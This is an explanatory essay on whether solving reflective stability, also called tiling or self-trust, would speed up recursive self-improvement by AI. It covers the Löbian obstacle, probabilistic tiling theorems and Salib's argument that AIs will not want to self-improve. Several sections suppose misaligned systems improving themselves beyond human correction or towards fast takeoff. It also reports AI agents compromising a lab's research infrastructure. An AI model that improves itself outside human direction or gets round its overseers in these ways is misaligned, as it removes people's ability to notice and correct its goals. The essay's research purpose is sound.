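# Would solving reflective stability speed up recursive self-improvement?

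## What reflective stability is and why solving it might be dangerous

A system is reflectively stable if it is able to change its own goals or its way of making decisions but would choose to keep them. The idea comes from the theory of artificial agents, and it matters most for AI systems that can edit their own code.

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its parcel deliveries. The system's goal is to get as many parcels as possible to the right doors on time, and it can edit its own planning code. It finds a rewrite that would let it plan a week ahead instead of a day, and the new planner produces better routes in tests. But the rewrite also replaces the code that represents what a delivery is, and the system cannot tell whether the new version will still aim to get parcels to the right doors. It might instead aim for something that coincided with successful delivery in the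 tests, such as drivers marking parcels as delivered.

The new version would be the system's *successor*, a term that covers both a modified version of the original and a separate system that the original builds. If the successor pursued drivers' marks instead, that would be *goal drift*, an unintended change of goals during rewriting. If it kept the goal and designed an even better planner, which then designed a better one again, that would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement.

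The delivery system might choose to keep its goal and still be unable to tell whether a particular rewrite keeps it. There is a simple argument that most systems would choose to keep their goals. A successor that chased drivers' marks would get fewer parcels to doors, which is worse by the system's current goal. Omohundro (2008) argued along these lines that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions (the scores by which they rank outcomes) from modification. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the system foresees what a modification will do and judges the results by its current goals. A delivery system that instead judged each rewrite by the score the new version would give itself might well approve one that counts a parcel as delivered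 when it leaves the depot.

Telling what a rewrite will do is harder. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program pursues a given goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Self-improvement races* points out that this follows from Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science. A system can still limit itself to rewrites it is able to check, but it then has to give up the rest. The delivery system lacks *self-trust*, a justified belief that its future conclusions, or those of a successor that reasons as it does, are true or will serve its goals. A full solution to reflective stability would supply both a design that would keep its goals and a basis on which the system can tell that a rewrite keeps them.

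Researchers also use the term *tiling* for much the same idea applied to a property instead of a system. A property tiles if systems that have it approve only successors that have it too, so it repeats from one successor to the next like tiles across a floor. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates how a property can fail to tile with the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough. A satisficer will approve building another satisficer. It may also approve building a maximizer, which always takes the plan with the best expected result, because it expects the maximizer's results to be good enough too. Satisficing can therefore disappear at the first rewrite, even if no one makes an error.

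### Where the research came from

The research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mainly on the mathematics of AI safety. In 2013, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The paper modeled agents that approve the construction of agents highly similar to themselves, including in their goals, and looked for conditions under which this could keep repeating.

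They wanted goals to survive a great many rewrites, and the arithmetic explains why that is a demanding aim. If every rewrite carries its own independent chance *p* of ruining the goals, the chance that they survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, the goals have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rewrites and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. Testing each new version on sample problems, as the delivery system did, leaves some such *p* at every step. A mathematical proof is as strong as its axioms: if the axioms are true, a hundred proofs in a row are no riskier than one. That is why the announcement of the paper treats statistical testing as unsuitable for changes to code that affects how a system represents its goals, and suggests something like proof instead. (The figures above assume that failures are independent, and they depend heavily on how many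 rewrites there would be.)

Nobody involved expected real AI systems to run on formal proofs. The announcement describes the paper's content as very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defends it with an analogy to chess. On this view, someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power is confused about chess, and will not manage to build a practical chess program either. The most direct version of the formalism also had an immediate problem. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents a consistent proof-based system from proving that its own style of proof is sound in general.

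Checking a successor's decisions one at a time would not solve the problem. The delivery system cannot list the routes that the new planner will pick next month, because if it could, it would already plan as well as the new planner. It has to reason more abstractly, from how the new planner is built and what it aims at. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this kind of reasoning, about a smarter successor whose particular actions one cannot predict, *Vingean reflection*.

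More recent work studies agents that reason with probabilities rather than proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another, relative to a set of possible modifications, if it would not prefer to make any of them given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if the agent trusts its future self. They prove some simple tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, but they find some of their assumptions unsatisfying and describe the results as mathematical sketches. They think tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice, so the worry about a solution is, for now, about where the research leads.

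### The worry in four steps

With a solution in hand, the delivery system could install its better planner, and then the next one. This is what the research is for. It is also what makes some people uneasy about it, and the unease can be set out as an argument:

1. A lack of self-trust holds some systems back from rewriting themselves.
2. A solution to reflective stability would remove that restraint.
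3. The solution would work for any goals, good or bad.
4. Faster self-improvement would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

Few texts combine all four steps of the argument. Each step has published support, but mostly from people writing about other topics, and accepting one step does not commit anyone to the conclusion.

Step 1 rests on what we can call the *reluctance argument*: a system that can't make its successor share its goals will decline to build one. A short forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, argues that if people find it hard to give a very intelligent system the goals they intend, an AI system of roughly human intelligence will find it hard too, will know this, and will hold off improving itself. Salib (2024) makes the case at length in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Step 1 needs the word "some" because lack of self-trust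 restrains only a system that foresees the danger to its goals and gives it enough weight to stop. A system willing to gamble can improve faster, because it can choose from all the rewrites that will probably work and not only those certain to work, as the Center on Long-Term Risk post observes.

Part of step 2 already appears in the same forum post, as an exception to its argument. According to the post, the argument fails for an agent that is misaligned (has goals its makers did not intend) and can itself solve alignment, since that agent could improve itself without risk to its own goals. Step 2 adds that a method published by human researchers might serve the agent just as well, provided the method applied to systems of its kind. The post does not include this addition or any suggestion that people should stop looking for such a method.

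Step 3 has the firmest support of the four, because it follows almost directly from the definitions. Arbital gives the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that values only the number of paperclips in existence. It is reflectively stable because it would build only other paperclip maximizers. Stability therefore preserves a system's values whether they are good or bad. Similarly, the first theorem that Demski and colleagues prove holds whether the agent's utility, *u*, measures parcels, paperclips or human welfare. A solution might still help good and bad systems unequally, depending on which of them were held back by the lack of one.

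People at the AI companies and their critics say similar things about speed, which is the subject of step 4. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considered three possible futures: AI progress stalls, AI does most of the development work under human direction, or AI systems build their successors unaided. It expects the last two to move faster than the first and to leave far less room for preparation. Once AI systems build their successors unaided, it expects the pace of progress to be limited by computing power and efficiency gains rather than by how fast people work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. These claims are not about reflective stability in particular, but step 4 depends only on the general point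 that whatever speeds up self-improvement leaves less time for correction.

AI safety researchers have long had similar worries. They care about *differential progress*, which means speeding up safety work relative to work that makes AI more capable. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski describes the concern that most research speeds up both, so researchers ought to keep it secret or disclose it carefully. Tiling research is an unusually clear example. Demski and colleagues hope that the same theory will let an AI system judge when to trust its successor and let people judge when they can justifiably trust an AI system. If so, giving up the research to withhold the first result would also mean losing the second.

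Three views of the danger have grown up around these questions, and they part at different steps:

- On one view, solving self-trust would speed up self-improvement. It disputes none of the four steps, and it takes its main premise from the reluctance argument.
- A second view, associated with Yudkowsky and MIRI, holds that the research is needed because unstable systems would rewrite themselves anyway and their goals would drift. It disputes step 1. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a recent version: by default, AIs do not modify themselves in the way people would want.
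- The third view belongs to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took part in one of the 2012–2013 workshops. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* he argues that the problem will probably be solved on the way to human-level AI, or that people can safely hand it to such an AI. This undercuts step 2, since research done in advance would remove little that was going to last.

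### Systems that rewrite themselves and companies that build the next model

All four steps are easiest to picture with a system like the delivery company's, which decides for itself whether to install a rewrite. In this *self-directed* improvement, the system decides whether and how to change itself or build a successor, based on its own goals. In *company-directed* improvement, people make that decision, and AI does some or most of the work. For example, the delivery company's engineers might ask the system to write a better planner, then check the results and install it.

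Public discussion conflates two meanings of recursive self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that AI companies disagree on the definition. Some count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others count only a fully autonomous process. By the looser definition, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because programmers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

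The self-improvement that AI companies reported during 2026 is company-directed, though AI does a large share of the work. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By September, it was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, the Los Angeles Times reported. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. At OpenAI, coding agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organization by mid-August. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

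The distinction matters because the reluctance argument is about a choice the system makes. When engineers make the choice, a model's doubts about its successor's goals don't delay the work unless the model refuses to do it or does it badly. The company's own confidence matters instead, and companies have a version of the same problem because they can't be sure what goals the next model will have either. They can also slow development. In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It is hard to see how a theorem about self-trust would have changed that decision unless it applied to the models OpenAI was training.

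The boundary may shift. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that humans were less and less "in the loop" in improving his company xAI's Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027, the Los Angeles Times reported. Each decision that engineers hand over to the system moves the process closer to the kind that steps 1 and 2 describe. Anthropic says that one of the things it is least certain about is what would happen to alignment in a fully automated future. Models might find solutions that people have missed or, if they found none, be wise enough to halt development. But the occasional misalignment in today's models might instead compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control of them.

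## How Löb's theorem blocks self-trust, and what gets round it

The first attempts to give a system self-trust used formal proof, because proofs from true axioms do not become riskier as their number grows. Löb's theorem obstructs this approach by limiting what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, including what a system would need to prove to approve a successor that reasons as it does.

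A formal theory, *T*, is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. If *T* is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some of its statements describe *T*'s own proofs, because numbers can encode proofs. So for every statement *X* there is another statement, written □*X*, which means "*T* proves *X*". With an arrow for "if … then", the theorem reads:

If *T* proves □*X* → *X*, then *T* proves *X*.

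Anyone who believes *T*'s axioms will accept □*X* → *X*, which means that if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true. But *T* can prove □*X* → *X* only when it can also prove *X* itself.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof relies on three facts about provability in *T*:

- If *T* proves *A*, then *T* also proves □*A*, because *T* can check a finished proof line by line.
- *T* proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*). That is, *T* can prove that its theorems combine in the usual way.
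- *T* proves □*A* → □□*A*, which is the first fact again, this time proved inside *T*.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's techniques supply a sentence *L* that is equivalent to □*L* → *X*, or in words, "if *T* proves this sentence, then *X*". Now suppose that *T* proves □*X* → *X*. Then *T* also proves each of these:

1. *L* → (□*L* → *X*), from the way *L* is built.
2. □*L* → □(□*L* → *X*), because whatever proves *L* also proves what follows from *L*.
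3. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*X*), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □*L* → □□*L*, which is the third fact.
5. □*L* → □*X*, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □*L* → *X*, from line 5 and the supposition that □*X* → *X*.
7. *L*, because line 6 is equivalent to *L*.
8. □*L*, because *T* has just proved *L*.
9. *X*, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 6, and it works for any *X*. If *X* is the falsehood 0 = 1, then □*X* → *X* means that *T* is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A theory that proved □*X* → *X* for every *X* would prove every statement.

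### A system that tries to approve its successor

Suppose the delivery system is now as cautious as possible, and takes an action only after it finds a proof in *T* that the action is safe. "Safe" can mean roughly what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took it to mean, that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing of importance. The system has designed a better planner, which would follow the same rule and use the same *T*. Building the planner is itself an action, so the system needs a proof that building it is safe. Here is the natural way to look for one:

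1. The system reads the planner's code and proves that the planner will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. It needs to prove something slightly different, that the planner will take an action only if the action *is* safe.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs □(*a* is safe) → (*a* is safe) for every action *a* that is open to the planner. It does not know which actions the planner will choose, so it cannot make do with a short list.
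4. If *T* proved this for every *a*, then by Löb's theorem *T* would prove that every *a* is safe.
5. The actions open to the planner include driving the whole fleet into a river. A theory that proves only truths cannot prove that this is safe, so it cannot supply what step 3 needs, and the system cannot approve the planner.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how we would like a system to reason about a successor it builds: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, and therefore the successor's reasoning is sound. A consistent system that works purely by proof cannot establish that its own reasoning is sound, and this is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

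The obstacle matters even when a machine is not building anything smarter than itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine needs proved before it can act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in the same theory, but it still cannot act on the report. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows the proof will pass. The same problem can arise without an assistant. The machine may have a short proof that a longer proof of the statement exists, but if the longer proof is too long to carry out, the machine can never act.

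### Trust that runs down a chain

A theory can vouch for a weaker one. Let *T*+1 be *T* with extra axioms, one for each statement *X*, to the effect that if *T* proves *X* then *X*. Let *T*+2 add the same kind of axioms about *T*+1, and so on. A system that reasons in *T*+3 can approve a successor that reasons in *T*+2, because it has the axioms it needs at step 3. The successor can then do the same, one level down:

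| Version of the delivery system | Theory it reasons in | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*+3 | one that reasons in *T*+2 |
| 2 | *T*+2 | one that reasons in *T*+1 |
| 3 | *T*+1 | one that reasons in *T* |
| 4 | *T* | none that reasons in *T* or anything stronger |

After three rewrites, the system can no longer trust a successor's proofs. Starting at *T*+1000 would allow a thousand rewrites instead of three. Starting with an infinite stack of theories helps less than one might hope, because the first successor has to reason in one particular theory, and only a finite number of rewrites can follow.

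Each version can also prove a little less than the one before. A standard example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule. For each particular height of hydra, ordinary arithmetic proves that the player always wins. It can't prove this for all heights at once, but the theory one level up can. A parcel planner would probably never need such theorems. But a system meant to improve itself indefinitely would start with a fixed number of rewrites and lose some of its mathematics with each one.

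### Two constructions that do not run down

The obvious alternative fails in its simple form. It has trust run upward through a series of theories *U*₀, *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on, each with axioms stating that the next can be trusted. The theories all have the same structure, so raising every index by one turns a proof in *U*₀ into a proof in *U*₁, and *U*₀ can prove this. *U*₀ therefore proves that it can itself be trusted, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

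Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by putting a condition on each axiom. The axiom in *U*ₙ endorsing *U*ₙ₊₁ applies only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. For any particular *n*, the condition can be checked by calculation. The trick of raising every index at once no longer works, because it would require proving the condition for all *n*. That amounts to proving that set theory is consistent, and ordinary arithmetic is too weak to do so. Every generation can therefore approve the next without trust ever falling below the level of *T*.

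However, *U*₀ can still prove that if the condition held for every *n*, the trick would work and *U*₀ would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some *n*, and so that set theory is inconsistent. Mathematicians believe set theory is consistent, and the construction works only if it is. A system built this way would expect a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory to find one eventually, so it would be rash to put such a system in charge of anything.

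Their other construction uses a single theory for every generation. It adds a number, κ, whose value the theory leaves open, and a rule that if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This resembles the descending chain, except that no one has to fix the length in advance. With κ = 0 the rule does nothing, so the theory is as sound as the arithmetic it started from. If the theory is sound with κ = *n*, it is also sound with κ = *n* + 1. People outside the system can therefore see that its approvals are sound for any number of steps. The system can't prove this itself, because it can't prove that κ is above zero. It is also unclear what κ would stand for in a real agent's beliefs, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff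 did not propose either construction as a realistic design.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves in environments whose causal graph (a diagram of which events influence which) has a specific structure. It builds on earlier work by Fallenstein and Soares, which requires the agent to be able to prove some basic facts about how well behaved its environment is. An agent could prove few such facts about a street full of traffic.

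### Permission to act on less than truth

Weaver first considers changing the rule so that the machine may act on a proof of □*A* whenever it may act on a proof of *A*. This simple repair deals with the assistant and with the proof that is too long to write out, but it leaves other cases. The machine might prove "*A* or □*A*" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that, for every number *n*, *T* proves *A*(*n*), but be unable to conclude that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*.

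No consistent theory of this sort can prove that last conclusion in general. Let *A*(*n*) mean that *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in *T*. *T* can prove that, for every *n*, *A*(*n*) is provable in *T*. If *n* does not encode such a proof, a calculation shows it. If *n* does, *T* is inconsistent and proves everything, including *A*(*n*). Moving from there to "*A*(*n*) for every *n*" would give *T* a proof of its own consistency.

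Weaver responds by introducing a status weaker than truth, calling a statement *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In his system a statement implies its own assertibility, but no axiom leads back from "*A* is assertible" to *A*. The logic also does not assume that a statement about assertibility must either hold or fail. Under these restrictions the system proves, as a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because assertible is not the same as true.

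If the delivery system could treat "it is assertible that this is safe" as permission to act, it could accept the conclusions of a successor that used the same theory. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Trusting the successor on this basis requires someone other than the system to vouch for the axioms, and someone to express "the parcels get to the right doors" as a statement of arithmetic.

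Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same trouble in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. If □*X* means "the agent knows *X*", the proof of Löb's theorem still goes through, provided that the agent:

- can think about self-referential sentences;
- knows the consequences of what it knows;
- knows every theorem of the logic; and
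- knows that it knows whatever it knows.

Most such logics also include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Together with the theorem, this implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The most common logic of belief assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, but together with the theorem, this assumption implies that the agent does believe one. Ahrenbach relaxes the axioms and presents two combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem.

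It is not obvious how relaxing the axioms about knowledge would help a proof-based system. An agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, so it is natural to drop the axiom that rules this out. The corresponding principle for provability, □*A* → □□*A*, can't be dropped, because it holds for any theory *T* strong enough for arithmetic. Relaxed axioms can better describe an agent that reflects on its own knowledge, but a system that acts on proofs would still need a reason to accept its successor's proofs.

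### Why Demski turned to probabilities

Abram Demski has since said that he lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks that results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough, and that their solutions look much less suspicious than the devices for getting round Löb's theorem. He also considers maximizing expected value a better picture of how agents behave. The proof-based agent must prove a safety condition for every action it takes. Demski would rather prove safety properties of the whole system, show that those properties tile under assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly off. He still expects something like Löb's reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents. Soares and Fallenstein mention one such result, in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma because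 of what they can prove about each other.

(Not everyone agrees that the obstacle needs removing. Christiano doubts that a system needs formal trust of this kind, and some researchers would prefer designs with a fixed top level that the system never rewrites.)

The case for changing approach rests on the researcher Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues start from this observation. If the delivery system needs only to be confident in its successor's conclusions, line 6 of the proof no longer provides a certainty to build on. But Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same difficulties with self-reference carried over into early probabilistic logics. Demski and colleagues' own best theorem needs an agent that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky and others found a way to allow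 this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out.

### Why predicting a successor is not enough

Probabilities do not by themselves solve Vingean reflection, the problem of how to reason about a smarter successor. Soares and Fallenstein compare a "smart" drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Engineers could use existing program verification methods to make sure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general is a different problem, because it can come up with strategies that its makers never thought of. Its makers cannot check in advance what it would do in each situation, for the same reason that the delivery system cannot list the new planner's routes.

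Some results on self-trust still rely on complete prediction. Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed reflective oracles, a tool that lets probabilistic agents reason about themselves and about agents like them. It assumes a kind of computing in which any program can look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. An agent with that power can easily trust a successor, because it can foresee everything the successor will do. No real computer seems able to work like this. Even if one could, this kind of trust would cover only successors no better at planning than the delivery system, and the system has little reason to build those.

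The simplest theorem in Demski and colleagues' paper has the same weakness. It concerns Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The standard example is a game with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and under most decision theories it should refuse. An agent that follows one of those theories has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, so its way of deciding does not tile. An updateless agent pays anyway and has nothing to gain from a rewrite.

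Demski and colleagues turn this into a theorem by describing the agent with a *policy*, a table that lists an action for every observation. Some actions overwrite entries in the table. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behavior, whether or not a rewrite produced it. For any policy that involves a rewrite, another policy produces the same behavior without one. The two are equally good in a fair world, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

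The proof is sound, but the agent in it chooses its whole table in a single calculation. This settles every future decision at the start, so the agent has no later self to trust. Demski and colleagues call the result unsatisfying for this reason.

### Trusting choices one has not made yet

Demski and colleagues get closer with an earlier version of the theory, in which the agent works out one entry at a time and does not know what it will choose elsewhere. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory of the first choice in between, and pays $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives probability *p* to choosing green on the other occasion, green is worth $10*p* and red is worth $5(1 − *p*). It will press red whenever *p* is below one third, and an agent that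 does this would have good reason to rewrite itself. Any theorem must therefore rule out such cases by assumption. They first do this by assuming, in effect, that the agent considers its own decisions good, and they admit that this explains very little about how an agent can trust itself.

Their main theorem does more. Suppose the delivery system is considering a rewrite that would force it to take the coast road whenever it snows. The argument compares the rewrite with leaving the code alone:

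1. The rewrite is worth exactly as much as leaving the code alone and taking the coast road in snow anyway. This is a more detailed version of the fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than leaving the code alone and taking whichever road now looks best for snow.
3. That in turn is worth no more than leaving the code alone and taking whichever road the system will pick when it snows. Demski and colleagues call this assumption *faith in joint argmax* ("argmax" being the mathematical term for the option with the highest value).
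4. The system knows that it will pick by its usual rule, and it expects that rule to pick a road that also fits well with what it does today. So the last option is the same as simply leaving the code alone, and the rewrite is no better.

The result is Vingean because the system needs to know only how it will choose, not which option it will choose. The result also comes closer than anything in the proof-based work to an agent that trusts itself for a good reason.

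It still assumes that each rewrite changes only one entry in the table and forces no further rewrites, whereas the delivery system's new planner would change nearly every entry. Step 3 also requires the system to value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that it comes close to breaking the rule against prediction.

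The theorems also leave out the usual motive for self-improvement, which is to reason better. The delivery system would adopt the new planner for that reason, but the agents in these theorems already calculate the best option exactly, so no rewrite could improve their reasoning. The theorems show that an ideal agent has no wish to change, which is not enough for a limited agent that wants a smarter successor.

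### Systems that have not finished thinking

A limited agent is uncertain about things it could in principle work out. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of someone who knows exactly how a complicated machine is built but can't say which chute a ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs.

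*Logical induction*, a framework that Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016, does allow for it. The traditional test of rational belief is whether a bookmaker could offer a set of bets that the believer would accept and be certain to lose money on. A bookmaker with unlimited time to calculate could do this to any limited reasoner. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker can do this *easily*, judged by how complicated the betting strategy is and how much computing it needs. Demski and colleagues report that such reasoners have many desirable properties, including some that deal with the self-referential reasoning their theorem requires.

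This trust covers beliefs, but a system deciding on a rewrite also has to trust decisions. The framework falls short there because it does not support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the outset, when a logical inductor has done little computation and its beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and Martín Soto added conditions that allow some version of the theory, but not a very good one, and the work did not produce a tiling theorem. Demski has mentioned a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction, which he hopes to improve on significantly.

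A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to extend the main theorem to agents like these. It changes step 3 of the snow argument to let the system undervalue its future choice by some amount, ε. Every other step stays the same, so no rewrite can look better than leaving the code alone by more than ε. The system may also be wrong about how its choices fit together, or about whether it will follow its usual rule. Those errors are added to ε, which is reassuring, because small errors in a long argument could easily have multiplied. If results are scored from 0 to 1 and the three errors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, no rewrite can look better than leaving the code alone by more than 0.04.

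The note then shows that, under its conditions, the average error over all rounds tends to zero as the system learns. The learner tests hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended action and a predicted payoff, against what actually happens.

An average that tends to zero still allows errors to continue forever. A system that made a serious error in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would meet the standard. That is acceptable for choosing routes, because the system can choose again the next day, but less acceptable for rewriting its goals, because it might never get the chance to correct a single bad rewrite. The original reason for using proof was to keep goals intact through a great many rewrites, and this result does not guarantee that.

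The conditions are also demanding. The basic result requires that the system's actions in one situation carry no information about its actions in another. The note offers two ways to drop this requirement. One gives up the guarantee that the system finds the best policy overall. The other has the system keep trying every combination of actions, though ever more rarely. It need not install any irreversible rewrite, since by fairness it can learn what a rewrite is worth by acting as the rewritten version would. But some combinations are harmful even if tried rarely, such as one that sends a delivery company's fleet into a river.

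The note does not cover a separate successor that forms its own beliefs, which is the case that matters most for building successors. Its proof relies on the system using a single set of probabilities before and after the rewrite, whereas a proof for a separate successor would have to compare two sets of beliefs. The note also still limits each rewrite to changing one entry. With these limits, nobody could use the result to decide whether to install the week-ahead planner.

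### What a full solution would provide

A full solution would remove all these restrictions, so it would apply to a system with limited time to think, to rewrites that change most of its code, and to successors that know more than it does and have beliefs of their own. It would give the system justified confidence that such a successor would pursue the same goals, without having to predict what the successor would do. The proof-based constructions allow successors as strong as their parents, but they introduce beliefs that no one would want a real system to have. The probabilistic results have more natural assumptions but so far cover only very small changes.

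Even a full solution to self-trust would not tell anyone which goals to give a system. Soares and Fallenstein treat pursuing goals reliably, choosing beneficial goals and letting programmers correct mistakes as separate challenges, and self-trust belongs to the first. Demski can imagine researchers completely solving the part of the problem about limited reasoners and still learning little about when people should trust an AI. He suspects that this part mainly concerns trust between AI systems whose values are already settled.

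A solution would let the delivery system judge a planner it had already designed, but would not help it find improvements. Designing a planner that can plan a week ahead takes knowledge of routes, traffic and software, which a theorem about self-trust does not supply. How much faster the system could improve would depend on how many good designs it had been rejecting because it could not tell whether they would keep its goals.

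## The view that solving self-trust would speed up self-improvement

The reluctance argument is a reason to think that capable systems would turn down many good designs. If they would, solving self-trust could speed up their self-improvement a great deal. Most people who make the argument find it reassuring. The worry about self-trust research is that it could remove the reason for the reluctance.

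*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* concludes that a misaligned AI could not make a "fast takeoff", a rapid climb to superhuman ability, unless it could solve alignment itself. The post does not explain why an AI should find alignment as hard as people do. The AI's job might be easier, because it only has to pass on goals it already has, while people have to work out what they want and then express it. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, devotes much of his paper to this point.

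### Why a system can't just copy its goals

Salib begins with the usual argument that powerful AI threatens people. Its premises are that alignment is hard, that a system can be highly capable whatever its goals are, and that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and protect itself. None of these depends on who is building the new system, so a machine that builds a smarter machine runs the same risk that its own makers ran. (Salib writes of AIs "fearing" their successors, but he means only that they would act as if they did.)

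He then considers ways to avoid this problem. Suppose the delivery company trained its system by rewarding it with a score, and the system can read the scoring formula. It could train its successor on a copy of the formula. But if the formula counts the parcels delivered by the system being trained, the successor's goal will be to deliver parcels itself, and the two will compete for the same vans. Salib expects most formulas to be of this kind, because a system learns little from rewards for what others do.

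The system could instead tie its successor to the same score, a single number stored in one place. Salib thinks this would fail too, because a system trained on a score may learn to pursue something else that went along with high scores during training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a simple game where each chest needed a key. It earned points only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more. The researchers then moved it to a version with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

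In the same way, the delivery system may have learned to care about short routes, and a successor trained on the same score may learn to care about full vans. The successor could score better and still be a disaster by the standards of the system that built it. To prevent this, the system would have to copy its actual goal, which is spread across billions of numbers in a neural network. It would first have to find and interpret that goal, which is also one of the main things people would have to do to align AI. Salib concludes that the two problems are about equally hard.

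This obstacle differs from the Löbian one, which arises even when a system's goal is written out in symbols. Salib is concerned with systems whose goals aren't written out anywhere.

### Three capacities and six orders

A system might still improve itself, either because it does not see the danger or because it knows how to avoid it. Salib therefore distinguishes three capacities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its present goals. What a system does depends on the order in which it acquires them:

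| | Order in which the capacities arrive | What the system does | Salib's first rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| 2 | Improve, align, see the risk | Improves at once, as far as it can | High |
| 3 | See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can both improve itself and align a successor | Low |
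| 4 | See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can both improve itself and align a successor | Low |
| 5 | Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as far as it can, as soon as it can | High |
| 6 | Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as far as it can, as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers order 3 by far the most likely, because he expects easier capacities to arrive before harder ones. To see the risk, a system needs to know only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it must also be able to do machine learning research beyond the state of the art. Aligning a successor is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable system with the right goals. Anyone looking for a system with the right goals will probably find many capable systems without them along the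 way.

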